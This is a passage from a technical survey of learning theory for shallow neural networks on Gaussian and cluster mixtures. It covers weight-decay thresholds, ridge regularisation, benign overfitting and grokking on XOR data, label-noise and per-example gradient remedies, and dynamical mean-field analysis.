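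Cornacchia and Massoulié analyse this case in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*. Each input has N hidden binary variables s₁, …, s_N, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability. The d coordinates fall into N groups, and a coordinate x_j in group i equals s_i ξ_j, where ξ_j is a random number with mean m_j. The label can be any function of the hidden variables. With Gaussian noise, this model is the two-cluster mixture when N = 1 and the label is s₁, and the XOR mixture when N = 2, the groups have equal strength and the label is s₁s₂.

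They make three main assumptions:

- The total signal power, which is the sum of all m_j², grows in proportion to d while the noise per coordinate stays bounded.
- Every group carries at least a fixed fraction of this power.
- The activation function is a polynomial of degree at least 2^N that satisfies a non-degeneracy condition, which most such polynomials do.

The algorithm trains the layers one at a time. It first takes one gradient step on the hidden layer, using a batch of about log²d examples and small, equal output weights. It then draws random biases for the neurons, freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights on fresh batches. For fixed N and target error, the number of steps does not depend on d. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a network with about 2^N neurons, times a factor that depends on the allowed failure probability, reaches the target error with a number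 of examples that grows only as a power of log d. The computing time is still roughly proportional to d, since each neuron has d weights.

In this proof, the single training step moves each neuron towards a random combination of the N groups' mean vectors rather than an individual mean, so the neuron's input is close to a weighted sum of s₁, …, s_N. With high probability over the random initialization, settings of s₁, …, s_N with different labels give different sums. The output layer can then build the label from this sum, using neurons whose biases make them activate at different values of it.

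Even the span condition fails in the usual sense. With the step sizes in the proof, training moves each weight vector by a distance of at most order 1/log d, while its initial random value has length about 1, so the weight vectors remain mostly random. The movement still dominates the neuron's input, because the mean vectors have length of order √d and the random part of the weights is nearly orthogonal to them. As in the one-step analysis of Demir and Doğan, a network can be accurate while its weights stay poorly aligned with the directions it uses.

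Another theorem covers weaker signals for one kind of noise, in which each coordinate copies its hidden variable but flips the sign with probability p. The signal power is then d(1 − 2p)² and need only exceed a multiple of log⁴d. The batch size is about log²d/(1 − 2p)², so it grows as the signal weakens and reaches d examples, up to logarithmic factors, at the lower limit. This agrees with the d/λ examples needed to estimate a mean.

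The weaker-signal theorem uses ReLU neurons that all start from the same weights, so it needs an extra condition on the label. This condition excludes the product s₁s₂s₃, whose first-step gradient is zero by symmetry. The proof also assumes that N is odd, which excludes XOR. The main theorem covers both the product and XOR.

Cornacchia and Massoulié nevertheless used s₁s₂s₃ for their simulations, training both layers of a network of 1,000 ReLU neurons with ordinary SGD and batches of 64. They counted the fresh examples needed to bring the test loss below 0.05, for sign-flip noise and for Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance. At p = 0.2 the count was essentially constant in d once d was large enough. At d = 300 it rose as p approached ½. In the Gaussian mixture, p = 0.2 corresponds to λ of about 0.56d, or 170 at d = 300, a much easier problem than those at λ = 10.

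They also trained a network with 128 hidden neurons to recognise three types of cell from gene activity, using about 12,000 cells. For each d, they kept the d genes that varied most across cells. The curves of accuracy against the number of training cells were nearly the same for all d from 200 upwards. This fits the theory, but the evidence is indirect because the three types were already well separated in a two-dimensional plot of the data, and the network trained for 100 passes over the same cells with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight.

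Strong signals also remove much of the reason to train the hidden layer. By the scaling of Refinetti and colleagues, fixed features need on the order of (d/λ)² examples, which no longer grows with d when λ is proportional to d. Simple clustering methods also do well without labels. For sign-flip noise with groups of equal size, Cornacchia and Massoulié calculate that thresholding the estimated covariances between coordinates recovers the groups from about log d/(1 − 2p)⁴ examples. At fixed p, this is no worse than their guarantee for SGD.

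## How much regularisation is too much?

Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, while the data pull the hidden weights towards the class means. In a network with a hidden layer, both pulls are proportional to the current weights when the weights are small. Small weights therefore grow if the data's pull has the larger coefficient and shrink to zero if weight decay's does.

### The point where the network dies

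Take tight clusters and a neuron that responds only to a cluster with probability p. While the weights are small, the network gives each label a probability of about ½, so its residual on this cluster has size ½. Let v be the size of the neuron's output weight and m the size of its overlap with the cluster's mean. Then

dv/dt = (p/2) m − βv,

dm/dt = (p/2) v − βm.

Adding the two lines shows that v + m changes at the rate p/2 − β. The weights grow if β is below p/2 and shrink to zero if it is above. The threshold is therefore β = 1/4 for two equal clusters (p = 1/2) and β = 1/8 for XOR, which has four clusters with p = 1/4. Ben Arous and colleagues give the same values in their 2022 classification of resting points.

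If the weight decay coefficient is above p/2, the weights shrink to zero from any starting point, however large. Once the network's score on a cluster has the right sign, the residual there is smaller than ½, so the gradient's pull on the weights is weaker than the equations above assume.

Training is very slow near the threshold, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. With two clusters and β = 0.24, small weights take 100d examples to grow by a factor of e, and at β = 0.26 they shrink just as slowly.

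In their 2023 paper on spectral alignment, Ben Arous and colleagues prove that SGD brings the hidden weights of an XOR network close to the span of the means if the clusters are tight enough. They exclude β above 1/8, remarking that SGD then goes to the origin with no discernible preference for the directions of the means. That remark is too strong for tight clusters, because the part of a weight vector outside the span of the means shrinks at rate β, while the part along its mean shrinks more slowly, at rate β − p/2. With two clusters, β = 0.3 and a start at v = 1 and ‖W‖ = 1, the overlap after 20d examples is still about 0.15, while the part outside the span has fallen to about 0.002. The neuron then points almost exactly at its mean, although it contributes only about 0.02 to the score.

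Noise lowers the XOR threshold but leaves the two-cluster threshold at 1/4. For λ of 10 or more, the previous section's growth rate for a small XOR neuron gives a threshold of about ⅛(1 − 0.8/√λ), which is 0.115 at λ = 100. Equivalently, λ must exceed (0.8/(1 − 8β))² for a given β. This gives the earlier value of 16 at β = 0.1, but about 400 at β = 0.12. The 2023 theorems cover every β below 1/8 provided that λ is large enough, and this estimate indicates how fast the required λ grows near that limit.

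### Rare clusters should disappear first

For networks with a hidden layer, Ben Arous and colleagues analyse only equally likely clusters. When the probabilities differ, the calculation above suggests that a cluster with probability p has its own threshold p/2, provided the means are perpendicular or opposite and the clusters are tight. This is an inference, not a published theorem. For example, if the clusters in an XOR pattern have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their thresholds would be 0.2, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, so at β = 0.06 the network would learn three clusters and ignore the rarest.

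The training loss would barely change if the network missed a rare cluster. At β = 0.04, learning the 10% cluster still lowers the loss, including the penalty, but only by 0.002.

A trainable bias without weight decay changes the thresholds because it matches the overall label frequencies before the hidden layer has learned anything. The threshold of a cluster containing a share p of the data becomes p times the share of data with the other label. For a 10% cluster, the threshold rises from 0.05 to 0.09 if no other cluster has its label. It drops to 0.01 if only 10% of the data have the other label, but the bias alone then classifies the cluster correctly.

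Linear networks offer a close parallel. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) analyses them with squared error and the same kind of penalty on every layer. The singular values of the input-output covariance measure how strongly each feature of the data predicts the output. With one hidden layer, each feature's critical penalty strength equals its singular value, in the paper's scaling, so a rising penalty removes the weakest feature first. For a mixture with perpendicular means and one output per cluster, the singular values are the cluster probabilities, which gives the same order as p/2.

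Ladewig and colleagues also find that features disappear continuously in networks with one hidden layer but abruptly in networks with more. They offer some numerical evidence that these results extend to nonlinear networks.

### Below the threshold, weight decay mainly costs confidence

A surviving neuron grows until the probability the network assigns to the wrong label on its cluster falls to β/p. The squared output weights of the neurons at that mean then add up to log(p/β − 1), which is log((1 − 2β)/(2β)) for two clusters (p = ½) and log((1 − 4β)/(4β)) for XOR (p = ¼).

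| β | Two clusters: squared weight | Two clusters: confidence | XOR: squared weight | XOR: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.21 | 99.8% | 5.52 | 99.6% |
| 0.01 | 3.89 | 98% | 3.18 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 2.20 | 90% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 0.12 | 1.15 | 76% | 0.08 | 52% |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 60% | 0 | 50% |

Confidence is the probability the network gives the right label at a cluster's centre once it has found all the means. As β rises from 0.1 to 0.12, the XOR weights lose four fifths of their squared size, so a small change in β has a large effect near the threshold but very little far below it.

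The decision boundary is the same in every row where the weights are not zero, because the squared weight scales the score without changing its sign. The network makes the same predictions with less confidence.

A regularised network's probabilities can be far off. For two Gaussian clusters, the true log-odds of label 1 are 2λ(x·μ), which is 20 at the centre μ when λ = 10. A network trained with β = 0.1 gives a score of about 1.3 there. Anyone who needs calibrated probabilities would have to rescale the scores after training.

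As β goes to zero, the squared weight in the formula grows without limit, but only logarithmically. This fits the unbounded growth that Min and colleagues describe for weights trained without weight decay.

The boundary stays in place only because the clusters are equally likely. Suppose the XOR clusters at μ and −μ have probability 30% each and those at ν and −ν have 20% each. At β = 0.05, the squared weights are log 5 = 1.61 for the neurons at ±μ and log 3 = 1.10 for those at ±ν. The boundary then lies 56 degrees from the μ axis instead of 45, which enlarges the region assigned to the more common label. At β = 0.001 the angle is 47 degrees. At β = 0.1 the neurons at ν and −ν disappear.

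### Fresh data give weight decay nothing to fix

In 2021 Refinetti and colleagues tested weight decay on XOR with four neurons, λ = 10 and squared error. Their equations and simulations agreed well, and more weight decay only raised the test error. They point out that Saad and Solla found the same in 1997 for networks that learn from a teacher network.

With fresh examples at every step, the average gradient of the data term is the gradient of the test loss. The training objective is therefore the test loss plus a penalty, and no penalised solution can have a lower test loss than the best unpenalised one. Weight decay could still have helped by reducing the noise that SGD leaves in the weights, but under the cross-entropy equations it appears to increase that noise. When the clusters are tight, the off-span part of a neuron, relative to its overlap with the mean, grows in proportion to β.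 More decay leaves larger residuals, which make every step noisier.

The squared error can rise without the network misclassifying more points. With labels 1 and −1 and the loss ½(f − y)², the argument for tight clusters gives a score of size 1 − β/p at each centre. In XOR the squared error there is (4β)², which is 0.0016 at β = 0.01 and 0.16 at β = 0.1, while the sign of the score stays correct. Refinetti and colleagues plot the squared error, which penalises scores smaller in size than 1 even when their sign is correct.

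### With a limited training set, a strong penalty can be best

The result reverses when a learner has only n examples and fully minimises the training loss. Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) analyse this case in *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, for two clusters and a linear classifier W·x + b, with a ridge penalty (β/2)‖W‖² and no penalty on the bias b. They prove exact formulas for the test error under any convex loss as n and d grow in proportion, and their simulations at d = 1,000 match the formulas closely.

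For squared error and equal clusters, their equations simplify. With s = λn/d as before, the error is

Φ(−√(F · λs/(1 + s))), where F = 1 − (n/d)t².

At F = 1 this is the best error that any method can reach, so F is the fraction of the usable signal that the classifier keeps. The number t lies between 0 and the smaller of 1 and d/n, and solves

βλn/d = (1 − t)(1 − tn/d)/t.

A stronger penalty makes t smaller and therefore raises F. At λ = 1 this gives the following test errors.

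| Ridge strength β | n = d | n = 10d |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| 0.01 | 38.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 25.7% | 17.3% |
| 10 | 24.1% | 17.0% |
| infinite | 24.0% | 17.0% |

(Mignacco and colleagues add up the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so their ridge strength is βn/d in these units.)

With almost no penalty and n = d, the classifier does no better than chance. It has just enough weights to fit every training label exactly, including the noise, which requires very large weights in directions where the data barely vary. A ridge penalty removes this peak in test error. With ten times as much data, the gap in test error between no penalty and an infinite one shrinks to about one percentage point, consistent with the finding that weight decay does not help when data are unlimited.

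As the penalty grows without limit, W shrinks to zero, but the classifier can still work well because only the direction of W affects the classification. A strong penalty keeps all scores close to zero, where any smooth loss is nearly a straight line. Every example then has the same influence on W, and W points along the average of the inputs after the signs of one class are flipped. This average is the optimal estimate of μ when the clusters are equal. A weak penalty gives the most influence to the examples that are hardest to fit, and in high dimension these are hard mostly because of their noise. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) also finds that the error falls steadily as ridge strength increases and that the average has lower error than every ridge solution, provided the noise isn't concentrated in a few directions.

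### Why the clusters have to be equal

Mignacco and colleagues find that when the two clusters contain unequal fractions ρ and 1 − ρ of the data, the error rises to a plateau as the penalty goes to infinity. The plateau equals the smaller fraction, because the classifier assigns every point to the larger cluster.

Too strong a penalty hurts because it shrinks W but not the bias. For squared error, b settles near 2ρ − 1 as β grows, while W's contribution at a cluster's centre shrinks roughly like 1/β. Once β exceeds about 1/|1 − 2ρ|, which is 5 for a 40/60 split and 50 for 49/51, the bias outweighs W even at the centre of the smaller cluster. The best penalty is therefore finite. At λ = 1 with a 20/80 split, neither squared error nor the logistic loss reaches the optimal error at any n/d.

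Real samples are almost never exactly balanced. Among 1,000 examples from equally likely clusters, the two counts typically differ by about 30, so the problem should appear at β of around 30. Mignacco and colleagues report that this imbalance is why their simulations always reach the plateau at large penalties. In the table, β = 10 already gives nearly all of the benefit, which leaves a usable range between 10 and about 30.

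Choosing a better bias removes most of the error that too much regularisation adds, because the direction of W is not the main cause. Mignacco and colleagues show that the sign-flipped average with a well-chosen bias reaches the optimal error for any ρ.

Other departures from two equal round clusters also end the advantage of an infinite penalty:

- *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* extends the result to more than two balanced clusters, but finds a finite best penalty when the clusters have different covariances, and on the handwritten digits of MNIST.
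- *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) finds a finite best penalty even for balanced clusters when the noise produces more extreme values than a Gaussian.
- With a few directions of much larger variance, *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* identifies cases in which no penalty at all is best.
- *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) constructs a two-class Gaussian example in which the best ridge strength is negative. The many weak directions in the data already act like a ridge penalty, and a negative one cancels part of it.

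### Why a hidden layer cannot copy the trick

A linear classifier keeps nonzero weights under any finite penalty, while the weights of a network with a hidden layer collapse to zero at β = p/2. This happens because weight decay penalises the two differently. Let a be the strength of the function that a classifier computes along one direction. For the linear classifier, a is the length of W, and the penalty is (β/2)a². This penalty has zero slope at a = 0, so a small step away from zero lowers the total loss if the data loss has any downward slope there.

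For a hidden neuron, a is the product v‖W‖. For a given a, the penalty (β/2)(v² + ‖W‖²) is smallest when the two factors are equal, and it then equals βa. The penalty now rises linearly from zero at rate β, while the loss falls at rate p/2 when the neuron starts to cover its cluster. Learning the cluster therefore reduces the regularised loss only if β is less than p/2, which is the same threshold as before. The same effect makes the lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of the coefficients, set some of them to exactly zero.

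Just below the threshold, the scores are close to zero and each neuron becomes an average of the examples that activate it. This resembles the averaging that makes a strong ridge penalty work in a linear classifier. Strong regularisation might therefore also help a network trained on a limited sample of two equal clusters, though none of the results above proves this.

Recent theory on networks with a hidden layer mostly studies data other than Gaussian mixtures. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025) studies ReLU networks trained on a fixed data set with very small initial weights and very small weight decay. Early in training, each neuron either turns towards one direction determined by the data or outputs zero on every example, and weight decay reinforces this. The trained network is then equivalent to a single neuron. With K neurons, the guarantee holds with probability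 at least 1 − (3/4)^K, which reaches 95% at 11 neurons. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) starts from large weights and studies regression with a one-dimensional input.

Two experiments from 2026 found that moderate weight decay speeds up learning and stronger decay stops it. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) trained a small network with cross-entropy on a task where test accuracy becomes good only after long training. Raising the weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the training needed from about 10,100 steps to 2,300. At 0.3 and above, the weights fell to near zero and test accuracy stayed at chance. These weight decay values are not comparable with β, because the optimiser, AdamW, applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

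*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) measured how tightly the features of each digit class contract around their mean in a five-layer network trained on MNIST. The features contracted sooner with somewhat stronger weight decay than with very weak decay, but at 0.0005 the contraction stopped before it was complete.

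## What changes when the training examples are reused?

Under online SGD, a training example's noise vector leaves a trace in the weights, but no later input contains that vector, so the trace only adds a little randomness to the score. In practice, most people collect n examples and pass over them many times. Each noise vector then reappears with the same label on every pass, so the network can lower its training loss by turning its weights towards the noise vectors, which theorists call memorisation.

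### The mean against the noise

Gradient descent on a fixed training set only adds multiples of the training inputs to a hidden weight vector. Every input is a class mean plus a noise vector, so the weights grow along both the means and the n noise vectors.

With two clusters at μ and −μ, small initial weights, and steps computed on the whole training set, a step moves neuron i by (v_i/4)μ, in units of the step size, as calculated earlier. For a training example with label 1 that activates the neuron, this raises W_i·x by v_i/4. The step also includes the example's own noise vector with weight v_i/(2n). This vector has squared length d/λ, so it raises W_i·x by v_i d/(2λn). The mean's contribution is therefore s/2 times the noise's, where s = λn/d as before. The network fits its training set mostly through the mean when s is large and mostly by memorising when s is small.

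Memorising the training examples need not hurt performance on new points. A new noise vector is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones, so the memorised part of the weights only adds a random number to the new point's score. The mean's contribution exceeds the typical size of this number by a factor of order √(λs), which can be large even when s is small. The table below gives an example with d = 100,000 and λ = 100, and its last column uses Lelarge and Miolane's formula.

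| Examples n | s | λs | What mostly fits the training set | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.5 | memorised noise | 24% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | memorised noise | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | class means | practically 0 |

The middle row shows *benign overfitting*, in which the network fits the training set perfectly, including its noise, and still predicts well on new data. The weights there are poorly aligned with the means. After one step from a tiny initialisation at s = 0.1, the mean part of a neuron has length 1/4 and the memorised part about 1.1 (both times v_i), so the alignment with μ is only about 0.22. The span condition fails, but the classifier can still be accurate.

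### XOR clusters with wrong labels

In the XOR mixture, the mean is at a disadvantage early in training because the pulls from μ and −μ still nearly cancel at a random start, while nothing cancels the pull of an example's own noise vector. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) analyze the consequences in *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, using a true Gaussian XOR mixture in which a small constant fraction of the training labels is wrong. They train the hidden layer by full-batch gradient descent with the logistic loss and keep the output weights fixed at random signs.

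After one step, the network fits all n training labels, including the wrong ones, but its test accuracy is close to 50%. Some steps later, its test error on correctly labelled points is close to zero, though it still reproduces every wrong training label. This delayed generalisation is called *grokking*. Earlier explanations of grokking relied on weight decay, but this network is trained without it.

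The theorem needs a lot of room. Xu and colleagues give the noise variance 1, so ‖μ‖² equals λ, and for a large constant C they assume

‖μ‖² ≥ C n^0.51 √d and d ≥ C n² ‖μ‖².

The analysis also assumes a small step size, initial weights small enough that the first step outweighs them, and a number of neurons that is a multiple of n^0.02, which is barely a restriction. The second inequality means that s is at most 1/(Cn), so memorised noise dominates the weights by a wide margin. The first means that λs is at least of order n^2.02, which makes that noise harmless. Both inequalities can hold only if d exceeds n^5.02, which is about 360 billion dimensions for 200 examples, even with C = 1.

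The phenomenon also occurs in simulations that violate both inequalities. With n = 200, d = 40,000, 1,000 neurons, 5% wrong labels and λ = 1,250, 100 runs show the same sequence of a perfect fit with chance test accuracy, followed by good test accuracy.

### Why the fit comes before the features

The explanation for the first step is short. Each neuron moves by its output weight times the average of y_j x_j over the examples that activate it, with labels y_j = ±1. About half the neurons have positive output weights and half negative ones, so the kinks cancel when we add up many neurons, as in the ideal two-cluster network. What is left is a linear classifier whose score is proportional to

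x · (y₁x₁ + … + y_n x_n)/n.

This is the label-weighted average that appeared in Demir and Doğan's analysis of one large step.

When this score is evaluated at training example j, the example's own noise contributes y_j d/(λn), which is 0.16 in size in the simulations. The class means contribute only through chance imbalances, such as a few more examples at μ than at −μ, and this contribution is about 0.05. The example's own term is usually larger, so the classifier usually returns the label the example carries, right or wrong. A new point has no such term. A linear score also changes sign between x and −x, while in XOR these two points have the same label, so the classifier gets exactly one of them right and its accuracy on new points is 50%.

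The later steps depend on individual neurons. A neuron starts out active on a random half of the examples, and by chance this half contains more points from one of the two clusters at ±μ than from the other, typically by about √n. If the neuron's output weight is positive, the surplus tips it towards that mean, say μ. Once tipped, it becomes active on the rest of the correctly labelled examples around μ, and from then on its overlap with μ grows in proportion to the number of steps t. Neurons with negative output weights also feel pulls from μ and −μ, but these keep nearly cancelling, and their overlap with μ grows slower by a factor of about √(n/log n). After a modest number of steps the positive neurons dominate the score near ±μ, and the negative ones dominate near ±ν. (The theorem's waiting time is a constant times n^0.01, which hardly depends on n.)

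Meanwhile, the wrong labels stay memorised because the weights' component along each mislabelled example's noise vector also keeps growing. Under the theorem's assumptions, this component contributes at least order n times as much to that example's score as the means do.

Xu and colleagues prove this only for the first √n steps. Their proof requires the residuals of all examples to stay nearly equal, so that the wrongly labelled ones do not gain extra influence. They leave longer training as an open question. They also point out that the order of events changes when the signal is stronger. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett showed in 2022 that a network on the same kind of data can reach near-perfect accuracy on clean points before it fits the wrong labels, if training stops early.

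In this result, "alignment" means that the weights overlap more with the right means than with the wrong ones. This is weaker than the span condition. Under the theorem's assumptions, the memorised part of a weight vector is longer than the part along the means by a factor of at least order √n, so gradient descent has not moved the weights into the span of the means.

### How much signal makes memorising harmless

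Meng and colleagues locate the boundary between harmless and harmful memorising for XOR data of a simpler kind. The centres are ±(a + b) for one label and ±(a − b) for the other, with a and b perpendicular, and a fraction p of the labels is wrong. Gradient descent drives the training loss to zero in every case. If n‖μ‖⁴ exceeds a certain multiple of σ⁴d, the test error, counted against labels that are themselves wrong with probability p, is at most

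p + exp(−c n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d))

for a constant c. If n‖μ‖⁴ is below a smaller multiple of σ⁴d, the test error exceeds p by a constant. In the units used here n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) is λs, the same quantity that decided the matter in the rough calculation for two clusters.

The threshold follows from the growth rates of a neuron's overlap with its mean and its response to a fresh noise vector. After t steps, the overlap is of order s·log t and the response is of order √(n/d)·log t. The logarithms cancel in their ratio, which is √(λs), so longer training doesn't change whether the fit is harmful.

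In simulations by Meng and colleagues that vary n, d and ‖μ‖, the contours of equal test accuracy are straight lines when the axes are n and σ⁴d/‖μ‖⁴, as the threshold predicts. The simulations place the centres of opposite labels at an angle with cosine 0.8, while the theorem covers cosines only up to 1/2. Meng and colleagues have a second theorem for centres closer in direction, but it leaves a gap between the signal that suffices and the signal below which they can prove failure.

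### With other activations the race has one winner

The boundary depends on the activation function. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare the known cases in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. The last column gives the scale of n at d = 1,000 and λ = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Activation | How overlaps grow at first | Generalises when this is large | Scale of n |
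|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | at a steady rate | λ²n/d | 10 |
| ReLU squared | exponentially | λn/d | 100 |
| ReLU cubed | faster than exponentially | n(λ/d)^(3/2) | 1,000 |

(The theorems behind the table assume that d is well above n², so only the first row's example is in their range.)

With a plain ReLU and fixed output weights, the weights' overlaps with the mean and with the noise both grow steadily, so the weights end up containing both. With a squared ReLU, each overlap grows in proportion to its current size, at a rate of order 1 for the mean and d/(λn) for an example's noise. A moderate difference in rates therefore produces a very large difference in size. Once the faster-growing overlap is large enough to fit the training set, the residuals shrink and the other overlap stays near its starting value. With a cubed ReLU, the starting size also matters, and the noise overlap starts larger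 by a factor of √(d/λ).

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, prove this all-or-nothing behaviour for a classifier with activation z². When s = n·SNR² is above one constant, the network learns the class means and ignores the noise. When s is below a second, smaller constant, the network learns the noise and ignores the means. The training loss falls below 0.1 in both cases. In their simulations with 30 examples in 1,000 dimensions, the overlaps with the noise came to dominate within about 20 steps at s = 0.75, and the overlaps with the means did at s = 6.75.

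In a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove artificial noise from its inputs, the overlaps first grow at rates that do not depend on their current size, as in the ReLU classifier. Training can reach a stationary point where the ratio of the mean overlap to the noise overlap is of order s. When s is near 1, the diffusion model learns both the mean and the noise, while the classifier learns only one. The theorems assume that d exceeds n⁷ times the fifth power of the width, so the simulations, which use d = 1,000, test the mechanism far outside the range the theorems cover.

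The failure at s = 0.75 is due more to the squared activation than to the data. With λ = 25, λs is about 19, and a plain ReLU network would probably generalise at this value even though it memorises the training examples.

### Signal and noise in separate patches

Meng, Huang, Han and their colleagues, like the other overfitting papers, put the class mean in one patch of the input and the noise, perpendicular to the means, in another, so their data are not strictly a Gaussian mixture. They justify this setup as a simplified model of an image, in which only some regions are relevant to the label. Each neuron applies the same weights to both patches and adds the two responses.

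When every example contains a clean copy of the mean, noise does not limit accuracy, and two examples from the same cluster are enough to find the mean because they share that patch. If a network fails on such data, gradient descent has not used information that was available. In a true mixture with small λs, the data do not contain enough information for any method to do well.

In a mixture, the neuron's input is W·μ + W·ξ, where ξ is the example's noise, and the sum passes through one activation. Memorised noise can therefore determine whether the neuron is active on an example, and so whether that example's mean can affect the neuron's update. With a squared activation, the response contains the cross term 2(W·μ)(W·ξ), so a neuron that has learned its mean also amplifies noise. Neither effect occurs when the mean and noise are in separate patches, and their growth equations are then nearly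 independent.

The λs threshold does not seem to depend on the data having separate patches. Meng and colleagues note that logistic regression on true mixtures has the same threshold, and that Frei and colleagues' guarantee for fully connected networks on two-cluster mixtures has the same form. The evidence is weaker for XOR in a true mixture, because Xu and colleagues assume far more signal than the threshold requires. The all-or-nothing race at s near 1 is the least certain to carry over to true mixtures, because the papers that prove it all use separate patches.

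### Fresh label noise as a remedy

Two papers study ways to make a squared-ReLU network learn the mean when s is small. Huang and colleagues change only the labels, flipping each training label with a small probability, such as 10%, and drawing new flips at every step of gradient descent. A network can memorise the wrong labels in the data of Xu and colleagues because they are permanent, but it can't memorise flips that change at every step.

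Let F be the network's score for a training example's true label, and let q be the probability that a step flips that label. On a step without a flip, the network's overlap with the example's noise grows in proportion to 1/(1 + e^F), which is small when F is large. On a step with a flip, the overlap shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + e^(−F)), which is close to 1 when F is large. Growth and shrinkage balance on average when F = log((1 − q)/q), or about 2.2 at q = 0.1, so memorisation stalls at that level. According to Huang and colleagues, the overlap with the mean continues to grow, because all n examples contribute to it and the flips average out.

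For s below a constant, up to logarithmic factors, standard gradient descent provably brings the training loss to zero but has a test error of at least 24%. Gradient descent with label noise never brings the training loss near zero, but its test error is provably at most 2·exp(−c d/n²) for a constant c, a bound that is useful only if d is much larger than n². In a simulation with n = 200, d = 2,000 and s = 1.6, standard gradient descent fitted the training set but tested poorly. With label noise, the training loss hovered around 0.5 and the test accuracy kept rising over 2,000 steps. When a deep convolutional network was trained on photographs with added noise, the advantage of label noise grew as more noise was added to the images.

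The explanation of the mechanism is incomplete. The same residuals drive the mean and the memorised noise, and they average zero at the balance point, so the pull on the mean should nearly stop too. The remaining pull comes from the randomness of the flips. An overlap repeatedly multiplied by random factors just above and just below 1 will shrink unless the average residual is slightly positive. The flips' effect on the mean averages out over n examples, so this small positive average helps the network learn the mean. That average residual is proportional to the step size, which suggests that the remedy needs fairly large steps. The theorem assumes steps below about 1/(σ²d), or 0.002 in the simulation's setting, but the simulation used 0.5.

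### A penalty on each example's gradient

*Per-Example Gradient Regularization Improves Learning Signals from Noisy Data* (Meng, Cao and Zou, 2023) adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. Here ‖ξ‖ is the length of a noise vector, about σ√d, and γ is the strength of the penalty. The early growth rates, without constants and factors of the network width, are as follows.

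| | Growth without penalty | Reduction from penalty | Reduction relative to growth, γ = 1/‖ξ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the mean | ‖μ‖² | γ‖μ‖⁴ | ‖μ‖²/‖ξ‖ |
| Overlap with one noise vector | ‖ξ‖²/n | γ‖ξ‖⁴/n | ‖ξ‖ |

The penalty acts on the length of each example's gradient, which is large because of the example's noise. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ‖ξ‖ = 20, it subtracts about a twentieth of the growth in the mean overlap and twenty times the growth in the noise overlaps, so the mean overlap still increases while the noise overlaps shrink.

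The penalty is switched off after a set number of steps, because it would otherwise hold back the mean later on and stop the loss from converging. By then the mean is far enough ahead to fit the training set on its own. The training loss then provably goes to zero, and the test error falls like an inverse power of n. Without the penalty, the test error provably stays above 1/201. The bound is weak, but the simulations show a much larger difference between training with and without the penalty.

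Those simulations have n = 20, d = 400, means of length 1 and several noise levels. At σ = 0.1, where s = 5, every method learned the mean. At σ = 0.5 and above, where s is at most 0.2, only the method with the per-example penalty did, and its test accuracy was close to 100%. Penalising the length of the average gradient did not help. The per-example penalty also helped a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits with heavy added noise.

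This experiment also shows how much the separate patches matter. At σ = 1.5 the data have λ = 0.44 and s = 0.02. In a true two-cluster mixture with these values, an oracle who knows μ misclassifies 25% of points, and the best possible method with 20 examples misclassifies 46%, so no penalty could bring accuracy near 100%. In a true mixture, the remedies can be expected only to help networks with steep activations when s is small but λs is large. The label-noise simulation, with λ = 16 and s = 1.6, is close to that case. The best possible error in a two-cluster mixture with those values would be about 0.1%.

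### Following the weights through many passes

Most of the results above bound the error at certain times. Dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials, is used to describe the entire training path. The differential equations for online SGD require each new example to be independent of the current weights. When examples are reused, the weights already depend on them, so the current values of a few overlaps no longer determine how training continues.

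*Dynamical mean-field theory for stochastic gradient descent in Gaussian mixture classification* (Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues, 2020) analyzes reused examples for a network without a hidden layer, with n and d growing in proportion. It replaces the whole training set with one typical example and follows h(t), which is essentially the projection of the weights on that example's noise. The equation for h has a pull from the example whenever it is in the current batch, an integral over the past, and a random force correlated across time. The integral and the correlations represent the effect of all the other examples. Both are averages over the process h, so they are found by starting from a guess, simulating many paths of h, averaging to update the guess, and repeating until it stops changing. The overlap of the weights with μ then follows an ordinary differential equation.

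Mignacco and colleagues also change how SGD draws its batches, to obtain a continuous-time limit. In their *persistent* SGD, an example that enters the batch stays in it for a random time. Their computed curves match simulations with d as small as 500.

The two-cluster runs have λ = 2 and n = 2d, so s = 4 and the best possible error is 10.3%. Starting from zero weights, full-batch gradient descent reaches that error in its first step, which moves the weights along the sign-flipped average of the inputs. Every further step increases the test error, for the same reason that weakening a ridge penalty does. Without a penalty, the weights end at the classifier with the widest margin on the training set. With smaller batches, the test error reaches its minimum later and is lower late in training. A ridge penalty similarly reduces the late error, but without delaying the minimum.

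The same analysis also covers a mixture that no hyperplane separates, in which a central cluster has one label and two clusters at opposite ends of a line have the other. Here the classifier thresholds the square of W·x. By symmetry, the equations for infinite dimension leave the error at 50% forever, at the same kind of saddle as in XOR. They match the simulations only when they include the small initial overlap of a finite network.

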